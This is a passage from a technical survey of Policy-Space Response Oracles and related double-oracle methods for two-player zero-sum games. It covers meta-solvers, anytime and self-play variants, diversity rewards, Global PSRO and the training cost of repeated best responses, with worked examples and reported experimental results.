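This gives a much lower limit on the number of rounds. A response that does better than the restricted equilibrium must, at some information set, take an action that no policy in the population takes there. Each round before the algorithm finishes therefore adds at least one new information set to the restricted game, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of information sets, including those at the end of the game. PSRO's limit grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

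In Leduc poker with exact best responses, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO was after 150. It reached a NashConv of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the rounds that PSRO needed.

However, each round of XDO takes more computation, because it requires solving a sequential game that can grow as large as the original. McAleer and colleagues also built a version with neural networks and tested it on Leduc poker with 20 copies of every action. This version still beat PSRO, but by less than in the tests with exact best responses, because solving the restricted games used much of the training experience.

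Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) show in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that XDO's total work can still be exponential in the number of information sets. In the version they analyse, XDO halves the permitted error each time it expands the restricted game. It solves that game with counterfactual regret minimisation, whose error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so each halving can require four times as many iterations. After ten halvings, XDO can need about a million times as many iterations as at the start. Their alternative, Periodic Double Oracle, looks for new best responses at set intervals, and its total work grows only polynomially. In their experiments with exact best responses, McAleer and colleagues lowered XDO's permitted error by only 2% per round, so the number of iterations needed would have grown much more slowly.

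### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

A Nash meta-solver protects a player only against policies in the opponent's population, so each new meta-strategy can be more exploitable than the last. This is why exploitability rose from 1 to 2 in the four-strategy example when PSRO had found Paper but not yet Scissors.

McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, construct matrix games in which double oracle's exploitability rises in every round except the last. Exploitability also rises sharply in some games that weren't designed to make it rise. In the *Anytime PSRO* paper, McAleer and colleagues used a game in which both players adjust the inputs of a function, one to raise its value and the other to lower it. PSRO needed about five million training games to get back to the exploitability of the random policies it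 started with.

Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture over the current populations can reach. Adding a policy cannot raise it, because every earlier mixture is still available. The problem comes from how the meta-solver chooses among the mixtures.

### Choosing the least exploitable mixture

Anytime double oracle, from the same paper, chooses the least exploitable mixture directly. It solves a separate game for each player, in which that player may use only their own population while the opponent may use any strategy in the full game. If Π₁ is the first player's population, the first player chooses the mixture σ over Π₁ that gives

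max over σ of [min over all π₂ of u₁(σ, π₂)].

In the four-strategy game, suppose the population contains Rock and Paper, and let r be the probability of Rock. An opponent earns r with Paper, 2 − 5r with Scissors, and less than zero with Rock or W. Raising r increases the payoff to Paper and reduces the payoff to Scissors, so the opponent's best payoff is smallest when r = 2 − 5r, which gives r = 1/3. The least exploitable mixture is therefore Rock with probability 1/3 and Paper with probability 2/3. With this mixture, exploitability falls from 1 to 1/3 instead of rising to 2.

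Paper and Scissors are both best responses to this mixture. If the oracle returned Paper, which is already in the population, the population would not change and exploitability would stay at 1/3 in every later round. Anytime double oracle must therefore choose a new strategy whenever one ties for best. With this rule, it adds Scissors and reaches the equilibrium.

Until the algorithm reaches an equilibrium, at least one player has a best response outside their population. If every best response were inside, the unrestricted opponents could play their equilibrium strategies using the populations alone, and the two chosen mixtures would be an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm therefore ends after a finite number of rounds, though in the worst case the populations may grow to include every strategy. Exploitability never rises from one round to the next, but it may stay level for several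 rounds.

In a large game, the opponent has too many strategies to solve these separate games exactly. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution by adjusting the mixture while the opponent's response is still training. Each round starts with equal weights on all policies in a player's population. The opponent's new policy trains briefly against this mixture, and the algorithm then gives more weight to the player's policies that do well against the new policy. These two steps alternate until the end of the round, when the new policy joins the opponent's population.

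In the experiments with neural networks, the weight of policy i was proportional to exp(αSᵢ), where Sᵢ is its total payoff so far and α = 0.1 sets how fast the weights change. The algorithm updated the weights after every tenth training step and estimated payoffs from the last 1,000 training games involving each policy, so it needs no payoff table. In the same experiments, PSRO played 3,000 separate games to estimate each entry in its table.

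If the opponent's response were exact at every step, the average mixture would approach the least exploitable one. If each player's mixture came within ε of the best guarantee available, exploitability could rise by at most ε between rounds. Real training runs do not meet this condition. They may also fail to find new responses when several tie, so McAleer and colleagues suggest rewarding diversity.

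A simpler remedy is to run ordinary PSRO and keep the least exploitable meta-strategy found so far. In the 2024 experiments, this did only slightly worse than Anytime PSRO. It needs little extra training, because the responses trained in the next round can be used to estimate how exploitable the previous meta-strategy was. This estimate may be too low if training fails to find a good response.

### Adding a randomised policy

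Choosing better weights does not reduce the number of deterministic policies that an equilibrium may need. In the seven-strategy circle, even anytime double oracle must add all seven strategies. A single policy that plays each strategy with probability 1/7 would solve the game at once.

Self-Play PSRO is designed to learn a useful randomised policy of this kind. In each round, it trains the usual best response for each player and a second policy that trains against the opponent's best response. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent's response currently mostly plays paper, the second policy moves towards scissors. The opponent's response then moves towards rock, and the second policy moves towards paper. At any moment the second policy may be easy to beat, but its average over the round can be close to an even mixture. The algorithm adds both this average and the best response to the population.

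Both policies learn from the same games, so Self-Play PSRO needs no additional games, but it needs more computation and its populations grow twice as fast. The averaged policy is not guaranteed to be close to an equilibrium, but even a rough approximation may reduce population exploitability more than another deterministic policy would.

McAleer and colleagues compared the three methods in 2024, first with tables instead of neural networks. They used Leduc poker (9,457 states), a tiny version of Battleship (1,573 states) and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times (9,841 states). Anytime PSRO and Self-Play PSRO used about 800,000 training games per round. Self-Play PSRO had much lower exploitability than the other two methods in all three games, starting in the first round.

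They then used neural networks in three games, with the following training lengths and final populations:

| Game | Training steps per response | Final population, PSRO and Anytime PSRO | Final population, Self-Play PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 750,000 | 32 | 64 |
| Small Battleship | 750,000 | 26 | 52 |
| Repeated rock-paper-scissors | 300,000 | 74 | 148 |

Self-Play PSRO again reduced exploitability fastest for the same amount of training experience. Its lead was especially clear in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where the averaged policies had much more weight than the best responses after five rounds. This game may favour the method, because random play is an equilibrium there and averaging many different policies tends to produce nearly random play. The results in Liar's Dice and Battleship are stronger evidence, since random play is not an equilibrium in either game.

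McAleer and colleagues also tested Self-Play PSRO with the ordinary Nash meta-solver. In the neural-network experiments, it still did better than PSRO and Anytime PSRO, but its exploitability sometimes rose sharply in Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors. Both the averaged policies and the choice of mixture therefore contributed to the improvement.

The evidence for Anytime PSRO alone is less consistent. In earlier neural-network experiments on Leduc poker, it performed about as well as PSRO, though its exploitability fluctuated much less. In the 2024 tabular tests, its results varied more than PSRO's in tiny Battleship, and it finished with high exploitability in a small version of Goofspiel. McAleer and colleagues think the rounds were probably too short for the mixture to settle.

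Self-Play PSRO helps most in the early rounds. Later, the changing second policy makes it harder to find good weights, and exploitability tends to level off at a higher value than with Anytime PSRO. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching to Anytime PSRO after some rounds, but they have no rule for deciding when.

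## Which opponents should the next best response be trained against?

Anytime PSRO is one of several ways to choose the mixture of opponents for the next training run. A restricted equilibrium is the usual choice, but the best response to it is not always the most useful policy to add. Researchers have tried other meta-solvers, rewarded new policies for differing from old ones, and, more recently, trained several candidates at once and kept the best.

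### The main meta-solvers

Suppose the opponent's population contains k policies, listed from oldest to newest. The meta-strategy is (0, …, 0, 1) for iterated best response, (1/k, …, 1/k) for fictitious play, and a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game for double oracle.

Lanctot and colleagues saw opposite weaknesses in uniform and Nash mixtures. Uniform weights ignore the payoffs, so training against them may produce the same response over and over. A Nash mixture often gives most of the population zero probability, so the new policy gets no practice in situations that only the excluded policies lead to.

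As a compromise, they proposed projected replicator dynamics. It starts from a model of evolution in which successful types become more common. Let x and y be the two players' current mixtures and A the first player's payoff table. The probability of policy i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy].

The bracket is the policy's payoff minus the average payoff of the player's mixture, so policies that do better than average gain probability. The computer takes small steps of size δ. If a step pushes any probability below the floor γ/k, the algorithm moves the mixture to the nearest one in which every policy has at least that much:

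x ← P(x + δ dx/dt).

The second player's mixture changes in the same way. Without the floor, the process approximately solves for a Nash equilibrium. The floor keeps every old policy as an occasional training opponent.

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) used a different rule, alpha-Rank. If the players share one population, the rule can be pictured as a diagram with an arrow from each policy to every policy that beats it. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small chance of going backwards, and each policy's probability is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. If the players have separate populations, each point in the diagram is a pair of policies, and each arrow is a switch by one player that raises that player's payoff.

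The four-strategy game from earlier shows how much the choice can matter. Paper beats Rock by 1, Scissors beats Paper by 2, Rock beats Scissors by 3, and W loses to all three by 1. When the population contains Rock and Paper, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Rock, Paper | Payoff of Paper | Payoff of Scissors | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy only | 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | Scissors |
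| Uniform | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | Paper again |
| Restricted Nash | 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | Scissors |
| Projected replicator dynamics, γ = 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | Scissors |
| Alpha-Rank | 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | Scissors |

With uniform weights, the opponent still plays Rock half the time, so Scissors loses too often to be the best response, and the oracle returns Paper again. The population must keep this second copy of Paper, because otherwise the mixture would never change. The copy shifts the weights to 1/3 on Rock and 2/3 on Paper, which makes Paper and Scissors earn the same. Scissors therefore enters in the third or fourth round, depending on how the oracle breaks the tie. With a Nash meta-solver, it enters in the second.

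However, the uniform mixtures are less exploitable partway through training. Their exploitability falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, while that of the Nash mixtures rises from 1 to 2 before it reaches 0. Once Scissors is in the population, the uniform rule approaches the equilibrium weights gradually, as more copies are added. A user can avoid this wait by solving the final payoff table for a Nash equilibrium.

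### When alpha-Rank stops too early

Muller and colleagues used alpha-Rank because they wanted a rule for games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute and there may be several to choose from. These problems do not arise in two-player zero-sum games. In their tests on two-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, alpha-Rank performed about as well as an exact Nash solver.

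Alpha-Rank can also fail in a two-player zero-sum game. In one example, strategies A, B, C and D beat one another in cycles, some by very large amounts, while a fifth strategy, X, beats all four by a tiny amount ε. Starting from C, PSRO with alpha-Rank adds D, A and then B. The alpha-Rank mixture then puts probability 1/3 on each of A and B and 1/6 on each of C and D. The best response to this mixture is C, because its huge win against B outweighs its other results. C is already in the population, so PSRO stops without adding X, even though the only equilibrium is for both players to choose X.

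A Nash meta-solver would find X, because X would earn ε against the restricted equilibrium, while no strategy in the population can earn more than zero against it in a symmetric zero-sum game. Muller and colleagues fix the problem by changing the oracle to look for the strategy that beats the largest share of the mixture, rather than the one with the highest average payoff. This oracle finds X, which beats the whole mixture, while every other strategy beats at most half of it.

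### Rewarding policies for being different

A meta-solver influences a new policy only by choosing the opponents it trains against. Diversity methods also change the training objective, usually by adding a reward for differing from the existing population. A more varied population is meant to leave an opponent fewer weaknesses to exploit.

Most of these methods measure variety by payoffs. Each policy has a list of expected payoffs against the opponent's current population, and mixing policies averages their lists. A population's gamescape is the set of all lists it can produce this way. One method rewards a new policy according to the distance between its list and the nearest point of the gamescape.

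Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. The four-strategy game gives a simple illustration. Suppose the opponent's population contains only Rock, so that each list is a single number:

| Population | Range of payoffs against Rock | Expected loss of its safest mixture against a best response |
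|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper | 0 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Paper, W | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| Rock, Paper, W | −1 to 1 | 1/3 |

Paper and W cover a wider range than Rock and Paper, but they are a much worse population. W loses 1 to each of the other strategies, and mixing in Paper only increases what the opponent wins by playing Scissors. Adding Rock to Paper and W reduces the loss from 1 to 1/3 without widening the range.

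Adding a policy to increase diversity can waste a round of training, though it cannot make the population worse. Yao and colleagues also point out that a reward for unusual payoffs may train a policy to lose.

Their own method, PSD-PSRO, measures differences in behaviour. The new policy π maximises

u(π, σ) + λ D(π),

where σ is the opponent's restricted equilibrium, D(π) is the distance from π to the nearest mixture of existing policies, and λ sets how much difference counts. The distance compares action probabilities in the situations that π meets during play, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Finding the nearest mixture exactly would require solving another optimisation problem, so the program samples some mixtures and takes the closest. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary PSRO.

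Yao and colleagues prove that if exact solutions of this objective no longer add new mixtures, the population contains an equilibrium. They also argue that enlarging the set of possible mixtures lowers population exploitability, but strictly, it only rules out an increase. For example, adding W to Rock and Paper creates new mixtures, but the smallest possible loss stays at 1/3.

Yao and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly in Leduc poker and a five-card version of Goofspiel, and in both games PSD-PSRO reduced it more than the other variants they tested. In eight-card Goofspiel, PSD-PSRO's final mixture won 57.8% of games against the final mixture from ordinary PSRO and 63.0% against the one from a version that trains several responses in parallel. These win rates are weaker evidence, because one policy can beat another and still be easier to exploit. The best value of λ differed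 between games, and Yao and colleagues offer no rule for setting it in advance.

### Combining rules and evolving new ones

No single meta-solver is best throughout a run. In *Self-adaptive PSRO*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared uniform weights, projected replicator dynamics and alpha-Rank on matrices of random payoffs. In games with 200 strategies per player, uniform weights gave the lowest NashConv at first. Alpha-Rank then gave the lowest, and by the end both it and projected replicator dynamics had lower NashConv than uniform weights. In the four-strategy game, uniform weights were also safer at first but slower to reach the equilibrium.

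Li and colleagues therefore combine the three meta-strategies in each round:

σ = α₁ σ(uniform) + α₂ σ(replicator) + α₃ σ(alpha-Rank).

A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicts the weights from the settings and results of earlier rounds and also sets the length of each training run. The goal is a low sum of NashConv and training time, each divided by its first-round value. Li and colleagues trained one Transformer on data from random 200-by-200 matrices and another on Leduc poker, then used them in other games without further training.

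In all five sizes of random matrix, the combination ended with a lower average NashConv over 30 runs than any of the three rules alone. Of five sequential games, however, Li and colleagues report this advantage only in Negotiation and tic-tac-toe. For the 200-by-200 matrices, the weights on the three rules stayed close to 1/3 each, so a plain average might have worked about as well.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes a search for new rules. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to repeatedly rewrite the code of a meta-solver. It tested each version on four small games and favoured those with low exploitability after 100 rounds as starting points for further changes. The code for choosing training opponents could differ from the code for choosing the final mixture.

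The search produced SHOR-PSRO, a complicated rule built around regret matching, a standard method for approximating equilibria. The rule also shifts probability towards the policies with the highest current payoffs, gives a bonus to rarely used policies and changes several settings during the run. The researchers removed these parts one at a time and tested the results on 14 other games. Removing regret matching typically increased exploitability by a factor of about 19. Removing either the shift towards high payoffs or the changing settings reduced exploitability by about 4%.

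The researchers then wrote a simpler rule, PM-PSRO. It repeats these steps on the restricted game:

1. Compute each policy's expected payoff against the opponent's current mixture.
2. Subtract the plain average of these payoffs over the player's population.
3. Add the result to a running total for each policy.
4. Make the new probabilities proportional to the totals, counting negative totals as zero.

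The meta-strategy is the average of the mixtures over all steps, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the population size. Ordinary regret matching differs in step 2, where it subtracts the expected payoff of the player's current mixture. The search could choose different rules for training and for the final mixture, but PM-PSRO uses the same rule for both, so allowing them to differ brought no lasting benefit.

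On the 14 test games, PM-PSRO's exploitability was typically about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's. Both ranked among the top three methods in all 18 games when compared with standard meta-solvers. But these results come from a single evolutionary search, and PM-PSRO has no proof of convergence. Every test also used exact payoffs and exact best responses in games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. A difference of about 13% could disappear in large games, where training runs and simulated payoffs add errors.

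### Why the payoff table is not enough

All the meta-solvers above use only the payoffs of the restricted game. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that every such rule can fail badly. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N strategies, which takes at least N − 1 rounds. This is true even with exact payoffs and exact best responses.

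The proof constructs the game one strategy at a time, using the mixtures that the rule returns. The second strategy beats the first by 1. At each later stage, let p be the current mixture and e the most that any existing strategy earns against it. Let m be the smallest payoff that a best response earns against any of the earlier mixtures. There are two cases:

- If e is at least m, an existing strategy serves as the best response, and the round adds nothing new.
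- If e is less than m, the construction adds a strategy that earns the same amount c against every existing strategy, where c lies between e and m.

The added strategy earns c against any mixture of the existing ones. Since c is greater than e, the added strategy is the best response to p. Since c is also less than m, adding the strategy does not change the best response to any earlier mixture, and the earlier rounds would have been the same. Zhang and colleagues allow more varied payoffs, but a constant c is enough for this argument.

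A mixture earns zero against itself in a symmetric zero-sum game, so e is never negative and c is always positive. Each new strategy therefore beats all the earlier ones. The final strategy beats all the others, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it, but PSRO can add it only after adding all the others. If the first case keeps occurring, PSRO never finds the final strategy.

For a Nash meta-solver, the construction can produce a game with 100 strategies numbered 0 to 99. The higher number always wins, and a win with strategy j earns 1 − (j − 1)/100 points. Strategy 1 earns 1 point, strategy 2 earns 0.99, and strategy 99 earns only 0.02. As in Zhang and Sandholm's number game, each best response is only one higher than the largest number in the population. Starting from 0, PSRO needs 99 rounds, and after 50 rounds exploitability is still 0.5.

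A different meta-solver would be no faster in this game, because the best response to any mixture is either a strategy already in the population or the next number. A second theorem shows that the choice of meta-solver does matter in other games. For any rule based on the payoff table and any odd number S up to N, Zhang and colleagues construct a game with an equilibrium that uses S strategies. The rule again fails or has to add every strategy, but a different meta-solver reaches an equilibrium in at most S + 2 rounds. That meta-solver requires knowledge of the full game, so nobody could use it in practice, but it shows that the right training mixtures can exist even when the payoff table can't be used to identify them.

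Anytime PSRO uses some information from outside the table, but it still adds a response to a single mixture without comparing that response with other possible additions.

### Training several candidates and choosing one

Global PSRO, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, makes this comparison. Each round has the following steps:

1. Form 16 mixtures over the current population. One is the restricted equilibrium, and the other 15 are random, with every possible mixture equally likely.
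2. Train a response to each mixture. A single neural network learns all 16, taking the mixture as an extra input.
3. For each response, imagine adding it to the population and estimate the population exploitability that would result.
4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the opponent policy trained while making that estimate.

Step 3 works like a round of Anytime PSRO on the enlarged population, and the opponent's final winnings are the estimate. One network plays the opponent for all 16 candidates.

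An undertrained opponent makes a candidate look better than it is. This is easiest to detect when the best mixture barely uses the new policy, because such a policy cannot have improved the population much. Let q be the new policy's probability in that mixture, E the estimated exploitability of the enlarged population, and E₀ that of the old one. Let v be what the candidate's opponent wins against the old population's best mixture. Global PSRO ranks candidates by

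E + (1 − q)(E₀ − v).

If the opponent wins less against the old mixture than the earlier opponent did, E₀ − v is positive, and the score rises. The correction is largest when q is close to zero.

In the four-strategy game, suppose the population contains Rock and Paper. The best response to a mixture of the two is Scissors if the mixture plays Rock less than a third of the time, and Paper if it plays Rock more often than that. Each random mixture has a one-in-three chance of producing Scissors, so the chance that at least one of 15 does is 99.8%. Adding Scissors would reduce population exploitability to 0, while adding Paper again would leave it at 1/3, so Global PSRO chooses Scissors. Random sampling works here because Scissors is the best response to a third of the mixtures. In larger populations, a useful policy may be the best response to only a tiny fraction of the possible mixtures,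 so sampling could miss it.

The guarantee for Global PSRO depends on this fraction. In games constructed to defeat a given meta-solver, Zhang and colleagues show that the expected number of policies it adds is at most

2 + 2S / [1 − (1 − c)ᴷ⁻¹],

or N − 1 if that is smaller. K is the number of candidates, and c is now the lowest chance that a random mixture has a particular missing equilibrium strategy as its best response. With 16 candidates and an equilibrium that uses one strategy, the bound is about 4.5 policies if c is 0.1, but about 136 if c is 0.001. The result also doesn't apply to every game that is hard for PSRO. In the game with 100 numbered strategies, Global PSRO would still have to add them all.

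### How much does the selection help?

Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small version of Liar's Dice, and Goofspiel with 5 and 13 cards. Every method had the same total number of simulated game steps, and for Global PSRO this included the steps spent evaluating candidates. In 13-card Goofspiel, each training phase lasted 2.4 million steps, which Global PSRO divided among its 16 candidates, about 150,000 each.

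The table gives the estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs. For PSD-PSRO and for NeuPL, which stores the whole population in one neural network, the table uses the meta-solver that gave each method its lowest final exploitability.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
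| PSRO, restricted Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, alpha-Rank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| PSRO, uniform | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSD-PSRO, uniform | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| NeuPL, alpha-Rank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

By the end, Global PSRO's value was about a quarter of that of PSRO with a Nash meta-solver and about a third of the best NeuPL result. NeuPL was ahead early on but then improved more slowly. Global PSRO and NeuPL both share one network among many policies, so sharing alone does not explain Global PSRO's lead.

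These values come from trained opponents, so the true exploitability may be higher. The estimates are also noisy. Global PSRO's value rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million, although adding policies cannot raise true population exploitability. An error of about 0.03 is still much smaller than the final gap between Global PSRO and the other methods.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the exploitability of the mixtures each method produced, and Global PSRO again had the lowest. Its evaluation step already searches for the least exploitable mixture, so a good one is available when training stops.

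Diversity rewards had mixed results in the same experiment. In 13-card Goofspiel, they lowered the final value from 0.230 to 0.149 with uniform weights, and also helped with alpha-Rank and projected replicator dynamics. With a Nash meta-solver, the value was slightly higher with the reward (0.211) than without it (0.193). When Zhang and colleagues added a diversity reward to Global PSRO's own candidates, it helped most in Leduc poker and had small or inconsistent effects elsewhere.

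They also removed parts of Global PSRO in the four smaller games. Performance fell most when the only candidate was the response to the restricted equilibrium, or when the algorithm picked a candidate at random. Both the range of candidates and the way of choosing among them therefore matter. Replacing the estimates with exact population exploitability improved performance only modestly, so the estimates were good enough to rank most candidates, at least in games of this size.

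Global PSRO did better than ordinary PSRO with every meta-solver in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and both versions of Goofspiel. The exception was Kuhn poker, where PSRO with a Nash meta-solver could do slightly better. Zhang and colleagues explain that Kuhn poker is so small that a few policies make the restricted game resemble the full one, so extra information about outside opponents adds little.

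## Why is it wasteful to train every best response from scratch?

Choosing better opponents to train against can reduce the number of rounds, but every round still needs new training runs. In standard PSRO, each run starts from a neural network with random parameters, so the network has to learn how to play the game before it can learn to beat particular opponents.

### What a PSRO run costs

Suppose PSRO runs for R rounds with n players and trains each response for L steps, where a step is one decision in a training game. Training then takes

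R × n × L steps.

Suppose two players each train one new response per round for 20 rounds, and each response takes 10 million steps. Training them all takes 20 × 2 × 10 million = 400 million steps.

Payoff simulation adds to this. If each population starts with one policy, it has 21 after 20 rounds, and the payoff table has 21² = 441 entries. With 1,000 games per entry and 50 steps per game (also invented figures), filling the table takes about 22 million steps, or 5% of the total. A simulated step also takes less compute than a training step, because the program doesn't update a network.

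Faster training saves a smaller share of the games when each response needs few games to train. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu and colleagues estimate that one response usually takes only about 10,000 games. At 1,000 games per entry, once each population has ten policies, filling in the new payoff entries takes about as many games as training two such responses. From then on, faster training could save at most about half of the games, and a smaller share as the populations grow.

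In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) ran PSRO for 100 rounds on two small poker games, with 10,000 training games per response, or 2 million in total. In three games with continuous movement, they used 50 rounds and 50,000 training games per response, or 5 million in total. Their own method halves these totals by training both players on the same games, but they acknowledge that it still needs far more experience than typical methods for multi-agent learning. Populations can also grow much larger than in these experiments. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) mention a PSRO variant for the video game StarCraft that built up close to a thousand agents.

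Using more computers only partly reduces the training time. Both players' responses can train at the same time, but the opponents for the next round don't exist until the current round ends. According to *Pipeline PSRO* (2020), training policies one after another can make PSRO slow even if every round adds a policy that the equilibrium uses.

The number of rounds depends largely on the game and the meta-solver, while the number of steps per response also depends on what the policy has already learned when training starts.

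### What changes between rounds and what stays the same

*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) points out that only the opponent's mixture changes from one round to the next. The new mixture often contains policies from earlier rounds, yet each training run starts from scratch.

The learner's environment can be written as a formula that separates the two parts. Let s be the state of the game, including everything that has happened so far, and let a and b be the actions of the learner and the opponent. If σ is the opponent's mixture, the probability that the next state is s′ is

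P(s′ | s, a; σ) = Σ σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible actions. P(s′ | s, a, b) comes from the rules of the game and never changes. σ(b | s) is the probability that an opponent drawn from the mixture takes action b in that state, and this is the only part that differs between rounds.

Much of what a learner needs to know depends only on the rules. In a street chase, a fugitive has to learn which streets connect and which are dead ends, whatever the police do. In Lanctot and colleagues' poker experiment, every new policy had to learn which moves were legal. This knowledge is a transferable skill because it helps against almost any opponent. Opponent-specific play, such as avoiding a bridge where the police always wait under one policy, may be useless or harmful against the next mixture. Some behaviour falls in between, such as folding weak hands in poker,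 which is sensible against most players but loses money against one who bluffs constantly.

When Lanctot and colleagues introduced PSRO, they warned that in complex environments, a learner that starts from scratch may have to relearn much of the basic behaviour from the previous round. This was one reason they developed a parallel version of PSRO.

In the invented example, suppose 6 million of each response's 10 million steps go towards skills that every response needs. The first response for each player has to learn these skills, but the other 38 learn them again. Relearning them takes 228 million steps, more than half of the training.

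The real share varies greatly between games. Rock-paper-scissors requires no skill beyond choosing one of three options. Liu, Marris and colleagues also studied simulated football with two players per team, where the starting policy applies no force to any joint. A player has to learn to move and control the ball before tactics matter.

### How far can an old response fall behind?

Sometimes the previous best response is still nearly the best one. A simple bound shows how much it can lose when the mixture changes.

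Let σ be the old mixture and σ′ the new one, and let d be the sum of the absolute changes in the policies' probabilities. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when the two mixtures have no policy in common. Half of d is the share of probability that has moved. If no payoff is larger than M in size, the expected payoff of any policy π changes by at most Md:

|u(π, σ′) − u(π, σ)| ≤ Md.

Let b be a best response to the old mixture and b′ a best response to the new one. Then

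u(b, σ′) ≥ u(b, σ) − Md ≥ u(b′, σ) − Md ≥ u(b′, σ′) − 2Md.

The first and last steps use the inequality above, and the middle step holds because b is a best response to σ. The old response's payoff against the new mixture is therefore within 2Md of the best possible. If the old response was ε short of the best payoff against the old mixture, the bound becomes 2Md + ε. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek prove an equivalent result to show that training against a slightly altered mixture does limited harm.

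Under a uniform meta-solver, the mixture changes slowly. When the population grows from k to k + 1 policies, each old policy's probability falls from 1/k to 1/(k + 1). The old policies lose 1/(k + 1) in total and the new policy gains the same amount, so d = 2/(k + 1). At the step from 19 to 20 policies, d is 0.1. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the old response's expected payoff against the new mixture is therefore within 0.2 of the best possible. The gap is actually at most 0.1, because the old response is still a best response to the 19 old policies and can fall short only against the new one, which appears in one game out of 20. A learner that starts from scratch here spends 95% of its games against the same opponents as the previous learner.

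A restricted Nash equilibrium can change completely between rounds. In the four-strategy game from earlier, the second round moves the meta-strategy from always playing Rock to always playing Paper, so d is 2. The largest payoff is 3, so the bound allows a loss of 12. But no two payoffs in this game differ by more than 6, so the bound gives no information. The old response, Paper, earns 0 against the new meta-strategy, while Scissors earns 2.

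A large change doesn't always make the old response worse. In the next round, the mixture moves from Paper alone to Rock with probability 1/3, Paper with 1/2 and Scissors with 1/6. Here d is 1, and the bound is again too loose to help. The old response, Scissors, and the best response both earn 0 against this mixture.

When the mixture changes drastically, a new policy can discard what the previous one learned, which Wellman and colleagues call "thrashing." Limiting the change in the mixture reduces thrashing, but it also limits what can be discovered in a round. If the old response is within 2Md of the best response to the new mixture, a new policy can improve on it by at most 2Md against that mixture. In the four-strategy game, for example, uniform weights kept Paper as a best response but delayed the discovery of Scissors.

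### Can skills carry over when the best response changes?

The bound compares payoffs, not training times. A policy that loses badly to the new mixture may still have skills that speed up training, but we can only find out by experiment.

Liu, Marris and colleagues tested this in running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors with movement. Two players collect items representing rock, paper and scissors, and their collections determine the winner when they meet. Each player sees only a small area ahead, so a good player has to infer what the opponent is collecting.

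The researchers took a fixed population from an earlier run and trained new policies against restricted equilibria over its first two, four or seven members. Some learners started with random parameters. Others started with the trained parts of a network that process observations and store memories, and with random parameters elsewhere.

Learners that started with random parameters found an effective response to the mixture of the first two policies, but more slowly than learners that started with trained parts. Against the stronger mixtures of four and seven policies, the learners with random parameters failed even after long training, while those with trained parts succeeded. Starting from scratch can therefore prevent PSRO from finding a useful policy. However, the trained parts came from the same run as the opponents, so they may have contained knowledge of those opponents as well as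 general skills. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

When Liu, Marris and colleagues started each PSRO response from a full copy of the previous round's final policy, the resulting populations were as easy to exploit as those trained from random parameters. The researchers suspect that the copied policies had not learned anything general enough to support a different strategy.

Methods for reusing earlier learning differ in what they keep, and some information is better discarded. The optimiser is the part of the training program that uses statistics from past updates to set the size of new ones. Liu and colleagues report in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that PSRO variants generally performed better when they reset the optimiser each round.

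### Why not just stop training sooner?

Shorter training runs use less compute, but they produce weaker responses. PSRO can still make progress with a response that isn't the best, as long as it gets a higher payoff than the current meta-strategy does.

A response that doesn't improve on the restricted equilibrium is usually wasted under a Nash meta-solver. If neither player's new policy does, the old mixtures are still an equilibrium of the enlarged restricted game, and the next round may train against the same opponents. The payoff table still grows. If the opponent has 20 policies, one useless response requires 20 new entries, or 20,000 games at 1,000 per entry, and every later opponent policy has to play it too. With uniform weights, the useless response also takes up a share of all later training games.

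Weak responses can also change which meta-solver works best. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) tested two kinds of error separately. First, they computed an exact best response and then, with probability 0.1 at each information set, replaced its action with a random legal one. Second, they computed an exact best response to only ten policies sampled from the opponent's mixture, so the only error was a slightly inaccurate estimate of that mixture.

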